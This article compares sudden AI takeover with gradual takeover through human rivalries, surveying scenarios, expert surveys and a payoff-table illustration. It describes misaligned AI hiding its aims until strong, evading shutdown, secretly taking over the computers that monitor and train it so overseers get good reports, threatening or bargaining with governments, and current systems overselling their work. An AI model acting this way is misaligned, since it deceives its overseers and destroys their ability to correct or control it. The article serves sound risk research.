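# Gradual AI takeover through human conflict compared with sudden takeover

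## What is being compared

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over human affairs and people can no longer take it back. Researchers who take the possibility seriously disagree about how it would happen. Some expect a sudden takeover, in which AI systems far stronger than any opponent take control within days to months, with little need of human allies. Others expect a gradual takeover through human conflict, in which AI systems serve as the advisers, weapons or allies of competing factions. A faction can be any group that seeks power, such as a state, a party, an army, a company or a rebel movement. Each faction gives its AI systems a little more power in order to beat the others, and by the end of the contest the AI systems are in control.

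Two other accounts conflict with both views. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state because AI replaces them in those roles, even though no AI plans to take over. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group of people seizes power, using AI systems to do the work that once needed many willing people.

### Four terms and a premise

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Takeoff would be fast if AI systems that matched a good engineer in March could outdo every laboratory on Earth by April, and slow if the same progress took ten years.

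An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, give the example of developers who want less crime but train a system to reduce reported crime, so the system may learn to suppress reports.

Hard power is the ability to compel others by force, mainly through weapons, soldiers and police. A government that can send officers to a data centre to cut off its electricity has hard power over the AI systems running there.

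A decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world against all opposition. People disagree, even with hindsight, about whether a given lead was decisive. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group discussion led by Katja Grace (2014), a reader, JoshuaFox, suggested that the United States could have dominated the world if it had bombed Soviet cities in the first year of the atom bomb and quickly built more bombs. Another reader, Lumifer, doubted this because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Losing a few cities might only have led it to send its troops across the rest of Europe. Grace added that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group inside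 it would have found domination much harder.

Sudden takeover and takeover through human rivalries share the premise that some AI systems would want power. The usual argument is that influence helps with almost any goal, and that a system cannot pursue its goal once people have switched it off. A misaligned system would therefore have a reason to gain influence and avoid shutdown, whatever its goal. Experts disagree about this. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts and found that 51% expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, while 37% expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own.

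### Pace and means

Arguments about takeover often merge two questions. The first is how quickly power passes to AI systems, whether in days or over years or decades. The second is how they gain it, whether by overpowering everyone or by siding with some people against others.

The field's vocabulary merges speed with openness. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) records a distinction that several writers draw between "decisive" and "accumulative" loss of control. Decisive loss of control is an overt and quick takeover. In accumulative loss of control, threats and weaknesses caused by AI build up until some event triggers the loss of control. Because "decisive" means both quick and overt, neither term fits an AI system that wins quickly while hidden behind one side in a human war.

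Published scenarios cover all four combinations of pace and means. The scenario most readers remember from Bostrom's book is fast and needs no allies. In a world otherwise much like today's, a single AI system rapidly becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than people at every task, and takes control. Clarke and Martin call this "brain in a box". They also summarise a slower scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in which many AI systems spread through the economy without a sudden jump in ability. One of them then buys more computing hardware, invests more in improving itself, pulls ahead of its competitors and defeats all opposition.

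The other two involve human allies. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, imagines a conflict between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. That group wins, and by the end the advisers rule. He gives no timetable, so the scenario counts as fast only if the war is short. Scott Alexander, with help from Kokotajlo, described a longer process on the blog Astral Codex Ten in 2023. The United States puts a few AI systems in key areas to gain an edge over China, China does the same, and both put off dealing with the danger of misalignment. Alexander expected any such struggle to fit into three or four years.

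| | AI systems overpower everyone | AI systems side with some people against others |
|---|---|---|
| **Days to months** | "Brain in a box": one system leaps ahead of the whole world (Clarke and Martin, after Bostrom) | An AI adviser helps one side win a short war and ends up ruling (Kokotajlo) |
| **Years or longer** | One system among many slowly outgrows its competitors, then defeats them (Clarke and Martin, after Kokotajlo) | Rival powers keep giving AI systems more so as not to fall behind each other (Astral Codex Ten) |

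The rows are a rougher division than the columns. They measure how long power takes to change hands, which need not match the length of takeoff. In the lower left cell, AI ability and wealth build up over years, yet the final defeat of the opposition could take a week. Writers most easily overlook the upper right cell, because stories about factions usually assume a slow takeoff. Alexander contrasts his own story with those of "fast takeoff proponents" and names continuous progress as the key assumption. But a system that leapt ahead overnight would still begin without soldiers or factories, and recruiting a faction that already had them might be its quickest way to get them.

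### Where the factional idea came from

The idea came from the same reading group that argued about the atom bomb. Grace opened the discussion on 28 October 2014 on LessWrong, a forum where much early writing about AI risk appeared. JoshuaFox offered the Spanish in sixteenth-century America as a second example of a decisive strategic advantage, because a few hundred men had twice conquered a large empire without resupply. SteveG replied that the Spaniards had relied on killing or capturing leaders and on diseases they spread by accident. JoshuaFox agreed about the diseases but said the Spaniards had used hostage-taking and alliances deliberately. An anonymous reader objected that the conquerors had numbered far more than a few hundred, because many local rebels joined them, wrongly expecting to keep their advantage afterwards.

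Kokotajlo answered that objection about five years later. He accepted that the Spaniards, whom JoshuaFox had raised as a precedent, had local help, and argued that an AI system would have it too. He added that a takeover might therefore look like "the outbreak of World War 3 between various human factions", with the AI system manipulating events behind the scenes or serving one faction as its strategic adviser.

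His essay of 29 February 2020 developed the idea using three historical conquests. In it, the AI advisers become the real rulers and use the people who obey them to suppress those who don't. He argued that this might need no new physical technology, only better software for piloting drones, aiming missile defences, breaking into computers and persuading people. In the acknowledgements he wrote that the basic idea probably came from JoshuaFox's comment, though he had forgotten this while drafting. He also warned that he was not a historian and that his cases did not prove anything about AI.

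### How researchers sorted the scenarios

By 2021 so many takeover stories were circulating that researchers had trouble telling them apart. That September, Clarke and Martin compared seven of them on three variables: whether AI ability jumps suddenly, whether one AI system takes over or many do, and what misaligned goals the systems pursue. "Brain in a box" has a sudden jump and one AI system. In "Flash economy", by the researcher Andrew Critch, several systems become superintelligent over a few months, each run an industry, and agree to divide the Earth among themselves. The other five stories have no sudden jump.

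Their speed variable is therefore about takeoff, and none of their variables is about human allies. They do list competitive pressure, since companies and states in a race may deploy risky systems despite warnings. Human conflict plays its most direct role in the second part of "What failure looks like", by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In that scenario, AI systems that have learned to seek influence behave well until a crisis, which could be a war between states, a natural disaster or a cyberattack, after which people can no longer get rid of them. A war would give the AI systems an opportunity, but they wouldn't have to fight for any side.

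A more recent classification ignores how a takeover happens. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition of loss of control in the literature. They rated twelve scenarios by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop. This helps officials decide what to prepare for, but two takeovers with quite different causes can receive the same ratings.

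The one survey that asked researchers to weigh such scenarios against each other dates from August 2020. Clarke, apc and Schuett (2021), the second of them writing under a forum name, reported it in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They wrote to 135 researchers at leading organisations in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, which could mean extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They then gave a probability to each of these explanations:

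- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Several AI systems, which people have accidentally trained to seek influence, escape control.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure in place of what people care about.
- People fight a war that AI has made worse.
- People deliberately misuse AI.
- Something else happens.

The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "something else". Respondents disagreed strongly. Each scenario received an estimate of 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. They also had little confidence in their own estimates, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the scenario of a single hostile system, though Clarke and colleagues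 cautioned that this might only mean other scenarios had come to seem more likely.

The survey has a more basic gap for this comparison, because none of its options described takeover through human rivalries. The war option comes closest, but there people cause the catastrophe with their weapons, and no AI system has to end up in charge. Respondents who expected AI systems to gain power inside a human war could have picked war, influence-seeking systems or "something else". Clarke and colleagues acknowledged that the options overlapped and advised readers to treat the results as signposts.

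No later survey appears to have repeated the question. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), interviewers asked 17 AI safety experts how AI might cause an existential disaster. Takeover by misaligned AI was the most common scenario, though some interviewees rejected its assumptions and stressed instability, inequality or gradual disempowerment.

Larger and newer surveys ask about related risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in late 2025. The experts estimated that, if governments and companies add no new safeguards, the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 is 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities, 18.0% from the centralization of power and 16.6% from competition between developers or states. "Catastrophic" meant at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so most of the outcomes they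 had in mind may fall far short of a takeover. The competition category covered races that lead to the release of unsafe systems, not AI systems that gain power by serving the competitors.

In February 2026, 59 people answered the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*. Their median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. 43 of them wanted the field to put more of its next resources into work on takeovers by people using AI, while the group leaned slightly towards putting less into work on takeover by misaligned AI. These answers don't show which risk they thought most likely, since a person can prioritise a risk because it is neglected. One commenter objected that the organisers had invited a like-minded group and prominently featured memos arguing for more work on takeovers by people using AI.

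The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts, made in May and June, of harms ranging from cybercrime to global catastrophe. For many of the questions, the panel had to assume either slow or rapid AI progress. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel explained the difference by saying that rapid progress leaves governments and societies less time to adapt.

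## The case for a sudden takeover

The argument for a sudden takeover also starts from rapid progress. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether AI systems would be able to improve themselves very quickly, and their exchange was later collected in a book. Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). Its best-known defenders today are Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares is president, gives a shorter version of the case.

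The argument for a sudden takeover starts with AI systems doing AI research, which speeds up progress. One system, or a group of copies of it, then pulls far ahead. It is misaligned and seeks power, but it hides this while people can still stop it. It acts once it expects to win, and by then human allies have little to offer it. This would be a takeover even if the system spared everyone, so human extinction is a further claim. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

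The later steps don't depend on a fast takeoff. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call a very fast rise "decently likely" but say they only need to assume that AI keeps improving until it surpasses people.

### AI systems that improve AI systems

An intelligence explosion, a term from the mathematician I. J. Good, is a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that improves AI. MIRI expects one partly because software is easy to redesign and computing power is easy to add, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. MIRI's favourite precedent is the board game Go, where within a year AI went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest.

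Yudkowsky and Soares compare the loop to a nuclear chain reaction. If every 100 neutrons in a reactor's fuel led to 99 more, the reaction would die out, and if they led to 101, it would run away. Starting from a million neutrons, the first reaction would have about 43 left after a thousand generations and the second would have about 21 billion, so a tiny change in the fuel can decide the outcome. They suspect that intelligence has a similar threshold, because a human brain is much like a chimpanzee's but three or four times larger, and only humans have been to the moon. They admit that nobody knows where the threshold for AI lies.

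Go may make the case for a sudden takeover look stronger than it is. *The Problem* states that AI vastly outstrips people at a skill as soon as it acquires it, or very soon afterwards. A commenter on a forum copy of *The Problem* objected that this was false of chess, mathematics, essay writing and coding, where the gap between acquiring the skill and vastly outstripping people was often a few years and could be closer to ten. Another participant conceded that the sentence was hyperbolic.

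A wait of a few years doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, though. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a gradual version in which early AI systems speed up research a little and later ones do nearly all of it. The last stages take much less time than the first, so progress would be fastest just as the systems became most dangerous.

### How one system could get far ahead

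The faster AI improves, the more a lead of a few months matters. If ability doubles every three months, a company with a three-month lead has a system twice as able as its rival's. If ability doubles every week, the same lead amounts to 13 doublings, or a factor of about 8,000. Ability has no agreed unit, so these figures only illustrate how much depends on the doubling time. Yudkowsky and Soares think one company might find a last missing piece, such as better long-term memory, after which its system would pull ahead of its competitors.

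Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, expects AI to improve too slowly for the leader to escape before its rivals catch up. Extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, physical limits slow the growth of hardware, and the leading competitors are close together. Rivals could also form coalitions against the leader.

Defenders of the sudden view can argue that a takeover could happen even if no rival is far ahead, as long as the AI systems act together. The researcher Carl Shulman described such a case to Dwarkesh Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023). Many AI systems have takeover as a goal, so the ones that people rely on to police the others don't interfere. This argument needs separate evidence that many systems would cooperate.

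### Hiding until strong

People can retrain or switch off a system that reveals hostile aims while it is still too weak to stop them. A misaligned system that understands this has a reason to behave well until it can resist. MIRI describes the strategy as "Lay low and act nice until you have an opportunity to seize power" and says that even relatively unintelligent people can manage it.

The same reasoning makes safety tests hard to trust. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calls this the King Lear problem in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on his blog Cold Takes. Lear had to guess how his daughters would treat him once they had power, but he had seen only how they behaved while he held it.

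The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, doubts that AI systems could keep their aims hidden. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Barak points out that companies release a long series of AI systems, each somewhat more able and more widely used than the last. Every system would have to conceal its aims perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. An early system would also have to care only about takeover and be willing to leave it to a successor several generations later. Barak thinks people are much more likely to see larger and larger failures and learn from them.

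Yudkowsky replied that gradual progress doesn't remove the problem. People can learn from a failure only if they survive it, and at some level of AI ability "failure kills the observer". Safety methods developed below that level have to work the first time they are used above it. Another commenter explained how researchers could run out of deceptive systems to study. Suppose AI systems can reliably hide their aims at a much lower level of ability than takeover requires. Researchers could then catch and study only the systems that lie badly, and would have to hope that their methods also worked on the ones they couldn't catch.

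Current AI systems give Barak's view some support. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that they oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. Users can find traces of these faults. But the faults look more like sloppy work than a plan to gain power, and MIRI had expected the first systems that try deception to be bad at it, so they are weak evidence about what a much more capable system could conceal.

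Barak and Yudkowsky disagree more about how much warning people would have than about how powerful AI systems could become. Barak accepts that once AI systems run much of the world's infrastructure, they could cause damage up to human extinction if they all turned malicious at the same time. But he expects people to have had many chances to prevent this by then.

### When to act

An early, open bid for power would usually be a bad bet. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of success now and expects a 90% chance in two years. If a failed attempt means shutdown, the system does better to wait unless it thinks people are more than about 89% likely to replace or retrain it before then. MIRI therefore expects a superintelligent system to make itself indispensable or undetectable until it can strike decisively. It could prepare several methods at once and would need only one to work.

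A system that expects to be replaced soon has less reason to wait. In the discussion of Barak's essay, a commenter who largely sided with Yudkowsky conceded that a system with a 10% chance of success might still try, because this would be its best opportunity before more powerful AI systems arrived. Barak also objected that the argument treats takeover as all or nothing, when AI systems can do many harmful things short of taking over the world, and people would notice some of them.

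Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker systems might cause such incidents. In *Will there be warning shots?*, another supplement to their book, they argue that a system able to kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that gave people time to shut it down. The sudden view is therefore consistent with early attempts by systems too weak to win.

### The chess comparison and its limits

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how a superintelligent system would win, and MIRI says that predicting the specifics seems impossible today. Patel gave Shulman the usual defence on Yudkowsky's behalf, which is that a person who plays a very strong chess program can be almost certain of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. They can't predict those moves, because anyone who could would play as well as the program.

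Shulman accepted that nobody can say in advance which unknown software flaw an AI system would exploit. But if a takeover is likely, he said, it shouldn't be hard to outline roughly how it could happen. Chess players know that masters build up a better position and later convert it into captures. People likewise know something about computer intrusion, the control of robots and bargaining with human factions, and can ask how much each would help an AI system. Shulman assumed that the system would be at least as good at power politics as effective human politicians.

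His answer makes the argument easier to test, because critics can look for the step in the outline that fails. It also reintroduces human factions as one possible means of takeover.

Chess also differs from a real conflict in that both players start with the same pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal estimated that an amateur like titotal has a 1 in 24,000 chance of beating Magnus Carlsen, the top human player. The program Stockfish is rated almost 700 points above Carlsen. Titotal then asked when extra pieces make up for inferior skill. In a conflict with AI systems, people would start with nearly all the soldiers, factories and power stations. According to *Superintelligence 8*, from Grace's reading group, the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized Bostrom on similar grounds, arguing that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large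 gain in power.

MIRI answers that intelligence would produce better technology, which would outweigh humans' advantage in numbers, much as a modern army would defeat an eleventh-century one. The minimum MIRI imagines is a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than ordinary people, so each week would give them almost two hundred years of thought.

Faster thinking doesn't by itself speed up experiments. MIRI concedes this, and compares it to a car that goes a hundred times faster but doesn't make grocery shopping a hundred times quicker. It replies that fast thinkers can arrange their work around slow tests. Designers of space probes already do this with careful planning and cheap simulations, and very small machines can run experiments and build things faster than large ones. That would reduce the delay, but we can't tell from the chess comparison how much would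 remain, because that depends on engineering.

### Whether it would need people

Under Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two parties can both benefit from trade even when one is better at everything. MIRI replies that the law fails once the stronger party gains more by overpowering the weaker one. When cars replaced horses, people did not keep the surplus horses to trade with them. An AI system that could run more copies of itself and build robots would likewise have little work left for human allies.

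But until AI systems had robots, they would depend heavily on people, including for electricity. Their servers would sit in large, identifiable data centres. Shulman acknowledges that people could physically destroy these servers until the AI systems had their own infrastructure or controlled human society.

He suggests that people might build the infrastructure for AI systems to use after a takeover without realising it. If AI systems secretly took over the computers that monitor and train them, their owners would keep receiving good reports. Companies would go on building chip factories and robots, and rival states would build automated armies to keep up with each other. People would discover the takeover when an army disobeyed an order.

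In this scenario, people lose the ability to prevent a takeover well before any visible fight. Human rivalry helps supply the weapons, although no faction knowingly sides with the AI systems. Kokotajlo's AI advisers, by contrast, win by serving one side against another. Shulman's account therefore answers the objection about robots only by giving up the idea that AI systems could do everything alone from the start.

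### Defeat by numbers

Most of the case for a sudden takeover assumes that AI systems become far more able than people. Karnofsky argued in 2022 that human-level ability could be enough. Training an AI system takes much more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first system with roughly human skills could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky took the estimate from a forecasting model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumed, for the example, that such a system would arrive around 2036.

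The copies would outnumber Google's employees by more than a thousand to one and the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one. They would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money to rent more computers, and they could research ways to run more copies on the computers they already had.

The copies would have no bodies, and people could unplug their servers. But Karnofsky suggested that the copies could persuade, deceive or threaten people into renting property for them, where more copies could run safe from shutdown and build up equipment. Meanwhile, most copies would behave well, just as people planning a revolution avoid isolated attacks that are sure to fail. Having many companies and governments own AI systems would not protect people if those systems all sided with each other.

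The argument depends mostly on AI systems coordinating to overthrow people. Karnofsky assumed this for the sake of argument and asked only whether they could succeed. The AI copies in his scenario would also need human helpers at first and time to build up their strength. His argument allows for a sudden defeat without vast superiority, but it gives little support to the claim that AI systems could manage without human allies.

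### What people should see beforehand

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book lacks evidence for its conclusion. They run an AI company and have an interest in the answer, but their complaint has some force against a view on which the most dangerous systems look harmless. The view does have consequences that people can check, some stated by Yudkowsky and Soares and others implied by the five steps:

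- AI systems do a growing share of AI research, and progress speeds up as a result. If they did nearly all of it and progress stayed steady, the first step would be wrong.
- The leading system then pulls away from its rivals. If rivals stayed level, a single winner would become less likely, though several systems could still act together.
- Weaker systems misbehave in visible ways, and people mostly carry on. By August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares already counted cheating on coding problems, and attempts at blackmail and escape in laboratory tests, as warnings that the world had shrugged off.
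- If a disaster does alarm the public, a weaker system causes it, and people may draw the wrong lesson. After a terrorist attack planned with AI, for example, companies might ask to build stronger AI for defence.
- The strongest systems make no open bid for power that narrowly fails, and they don't need to bargain with a faction for protection. A series of serious attempts, each larger than the last, would fit Barak's view better.

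Good behaviour by very able systems would be harder to interpret, because a successfully trained system and one that successfully hid its aims would produce the same test results. In the discussion of Barak's essay, one critic of current safety methods said their expectations would change if systems almost never failed safety tests, or if researchers could fully explain how GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019, works internally. The second result would help more with detecting hidden aims, because it would be a first step towards checking a system's aims without relying on its behaviour.

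## The case for a takeover through human rivalries

The argument for a takeover through human rivalries is that AI systems could take control while still depending on people, because some people would willingly protect and arm them out of fear of other people. A misaligned system would only have to be useful to a faction that feared another, rather than defeat humanity as a whole.

### How power could change hands

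Suppose a state is losing a border war. Its generals let an AI system plan their supply routes. The plans are better than their own, so they let it choose targets and then direct the drones. A government at peace might have spent two years testing the system first, but this one doesn't have time. Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018) lists reasons why the makers of an AI system might set it free or put it in charge of a large organisation, including competitive pressure, desperation and sincere confidence that the system is safe.

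Once one power uses AI to expand its industry and weapons, its enemies have to follow. Shulman told Patel that a major power that stayed out of such an expansion would be helpless against one that had gone through it. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, compares this with colonial North America. A Native leader who was losing a civil war might get British help by letting the British settle in, and the leader's opponents would then need a deal with the French. People saw the danger but could not coordinate well enough to stop making such deals.

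After a year, neither army can fight without its AI systems. The officers who used to plan supply routes have moved to other jobs, and the fighting is too fast for anyone to check each decision. The chain of command has not formally changed. Sotala describes an AI system that officially only advises a company, but whose advice has never been wrong, so no employee will risk their job by going against it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) imagines a similar situation in politics, where politicians all but promise voters that they will approve whatever their AI advisers recommend.

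Then some people object, such as a general who wants the drones back under human command or a province that ignores its orders. The AI systems don't have to fight these people themselves, because many soldiers and police officers have good reasons to keep obeying orders. The enemy is at the border, the advice has kept them alive, and disobedience looks like treason. Kokotajlo places the takeover at this stage.

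In the last stage, the head of government refuses a recommendation and finds that nobody acts on the refusal. A leader who never refuses one might never discover the loss of control. The point of no return, after which people can no longer prevent the takeover, could have come months earlier, when the army disbanded the last units able to operate without AI.

None of the people in this story want AI systems to rule, and each faction acts for ordinary military reasons. But the AI systems must want power, at least by the time they turn obedient people against disobedient ones. Otherwise, the same war could leave two states that depend heavily on AI but still govern themselves. The process can also stall, for example if the two states make peace in the first month.

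### Four versions of the argument

Kokotajlo's version requires the least capable AI systems. His advisers need to be only somewhat better at strategy and diplomacy than the other side, and they don't need to be able to persuade anyone of anything. He thinks this could happen even in a slow takeoff, in a world full of weaker AI systems that people mostly control. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, published a year earlier, Kokotajlo (2019) used historical analogies to argue that slow progress could still give one party a decisive lead, but he later said that this argument contained a big mistake. The adviser scenario may hold despite the mistake, because an adviser to an existing army starts with that army's strength. Kokotajlo says least about the most disputed step in the argument, in which the advisers "somehow" come to rule.

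In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), Sotala argued that a fast takeoff would be enough to give an AI system a decisive strategic advantage, but isn't necessary. The advantage depends on which skills the system has and how far they exceed human defences. Because defenders have to stop every attack and an attacker needs to succeed only once, a small edge in one crucial skill might be enough. In his example, a system good at biological warfare and moderately good at logistics devastates human society, then rebuilds with drone factories that it had bought legally.

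That example only partly supports the rivalry view. It suggests that a system far short of superintelligence could be dangerous, but no human faction helps the system. Sotala also points out that a system that depends on human power stations would harm itself by wrecking them, and that it can attack sooner if it can confine the damage to its opponents. He doesn't connect this with factions, but a war between people roughly confines the damage in this way, because one side's power stations keep running while the other side's are destroyed.

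In another essay, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala treats a gradual transfer of power to AI systems as a separate route to takeover, but one that can also lead to a sudden takeover. A system that had slowly gained much responsibility might later find a way to become far more powerful. His 2018 essay includes a scenario that involves a human faction but no war. Google follows the advice of an AI strategy adviser and grows too powerful for society to restrain. Code written by the adviser then quietly sabotages other organisations' AI projects, and Google comes to dominate the world.

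In these stories the faction already has an AI system, but in Lukas Gloor's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), the AI system looks for a faction. It sends its source code and building instructions to foreign governments, preferably ones "who have little to lose and a lot to gain". It promises to help them dominate the world if they build a second copy and give it access to all their strategic resources. Gloor presents this as a backup plan in case people destroy the original or cut its internet connection. The system is already superintelligent, so this is still a sudden takeover. Gloor also notes that the closer the competition between development teams, the more reason each has to give its AI system risky access to resources.

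Shulman's account has both kinds of beginning. In one, governments authorise automated armies. The United States, the European Union, Russia and China would all prefer that AI systems not overthrow every government, but people in each argue that they mustn't fall behind. A country with a lead of a year or two can put off building a robot army that might turn on it. Once its competitors draw level, it can't delay without falling behind. The danger here comes when the leading countries are nearly equal, whereas on the sudden view it comes from a large lead, which lets one system pull far ahead of the rest.

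In Shulman's other beginning, AI systems that have taken control of their own servers bargain with countries that are behind (he mentions North Korea, Russia and China). These countries would supply workers and sites for robot factories and data centres that the AI systems control. In return they would get technology that let them catch up, including some with benefits they could verify at once. The AI systems could also make threats. If they could produce biological weapons, governments would hesitate to bomb their data centres, and states that surrendered could receive protection. They might also threaten a leader personally, and a leader who expects to die today may accept terms that are terrible for the country. Shulman found it plausible that "much of the work of subjugating humanity is done by human factions" acting in their own interests.

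Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help AI systems build robot armies. Shulman answered that the AI systems could promise good treatment to whoever cooperated and point out that if one government refused, another might accept. His answer is strongest for a government that already expects to lose. A secure government would have much less to gain, and it could warn the others. Shulman acknowledged that people often resist persuasion and that no single method was sure to work.

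Shulman also argued that AI systems might not need many allies if they made each one much stronger. By his recollection, American forces in the initial invasions of the two Iraq wars inflicted about a hundred casualties for each one they suffered, largely because their weapons were accurate. AI systems that were even better at finding and hitting targets could soon make a small ally too dangerous to attack. Patel objected that the Taliban and the Vietcong had outlasted a much better armed opponent. Shulman replied that American forces in those wars could destroy any fixed position, but legal and ethical limits kept them from crushing local resistance. He added that an AI system with access to billions of phone cameras and microphones could watch everyone. That reply assumes that the system already controls the phones and that the government has surrendered, so it better explains how AI systems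 might hold a country than how they would conquer it.

In one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, AI systems seize power before the human conflict begins. Two AI systems take control of the internet and many of the world's robots, then announce that they are in charge. Fewer than half of all people accept this, some because they would rather join a rising power than oppose it. A world war follows between supporters and opponents of AI rule, and the supporters win. Human division still helps decide the outcome, but no earlier rivalry brought the AI systems to power.

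### An illustration: two rivals and one decision

States have faced choices like this before. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes the security dilemma, in which each state arms to make itself safer and all of them end up less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed it both as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by arming whatever the other side does, and as a stag hunt, in which a state would rather hold back as long as it expects the others to do the same. Which model fits AI depends partly on how likely the AI systems are to turn on their users.

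An example with invented numbers shows why. States A and B each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to give AI systems authority over their armed forces. The table gives the value of each outcome to A, then to B, if the AI systems stay loyal.

| | B refrains | B grants |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A grants** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If either state grants authority, there is a chance *q* that AI systems later displace both governments, which leaves each with 0. Every value outside the top left cell is therefore multiplied by 1 − *q*.

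If A expects B to grant, A gets 1 − *q* by refraining and 2(1 − *q*) by granting, so granting is better whatever the risk. If A expects B to refrain, A gets 3 by refraining and 4(1 − *q*) by granting, so granting is better only if *q* is below 1/4. When *q* is below 1/4, granting is therefore better for each state whatever the other does, and both grant. At a risk of 10%, each gets 1.8, but each would have got 3 if both had refrained.

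When the risk of disaster is above 1/4, there are two stable outcomes, one in which both states refrain from granting authority and one in which both grant it. At a risk of 40%, each state gets 3 if both refrain and 1.2 if both grant, and in either case neither can do better by changing its choice alone. A state can therefore grant authority while believing that this carries a 40% risk of disaster, since refraining no longer removes the danger once its rival has granted authority.

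This may explain why writers classify such contests differently. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, presents a negotiation over autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, because the first state to build superintelligence could lose control of it, provoke a war or destroy its own democracy. With the payoffs above, such a contest can be a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is low and a stag hunt when it is high.

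**Trust.** At a risk of 40%, A does better to refrain only if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to refrain. At a risk of 30%, it needs to be about 78% sure. If losing to B were as bad for A as losing to the AI systems, so that the loser got 0 instead of 1, A would need to be 67% sure at a risk of 40%, rather than 50%. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. They also doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. If American officials wrongly believed that it was, they could start such a race themselves.

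**Beliefs about the risk.** Suppose A puts *q* at 10% and B puts it at 50%. A will grant. If B knows this, it will grant too, despite its higher estimate, so the less worried state's estimate determines what both do. Partly for this reason, Shulman wanted experiments that openly show whether AI systems would attempt a takeover. If both governments could see the evidence, each would be more cautious and more confident that the other would be cautious too.

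Shulman also warned that governments might round a small remaining risk down to zero. In the example, reducing the risk could leave both states worse off. If safety research cuts *q* from 40% to 20% while both states are refraining, restraint is no longer stable, so both grant authority and each ends up with 1.6 instead of 3. Small steps make the problem worse, because officials might dismiss a 5% risk as negligible each time. If they approve ten such steps and the risks are independent, the total risk is about 40%.

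**Verification.** If each state could see the other's grant at once and match it before it brought any advantage, A would compare 3 with 2(1 − *q*), and restraint would be better at every level of risk. Katzke and Futerman think states could verify a ban on superintelligence projects, because such a project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. An AI adviser in a defence ministry would lack both features, since it could run on the same computers as the ministry's other software and gain authority without anyone deciding to grant it, as officials gradually stopped overruling it. Agreements may therefore be harder to enforce on this slow route to takeover than in an open race to superintelligence.

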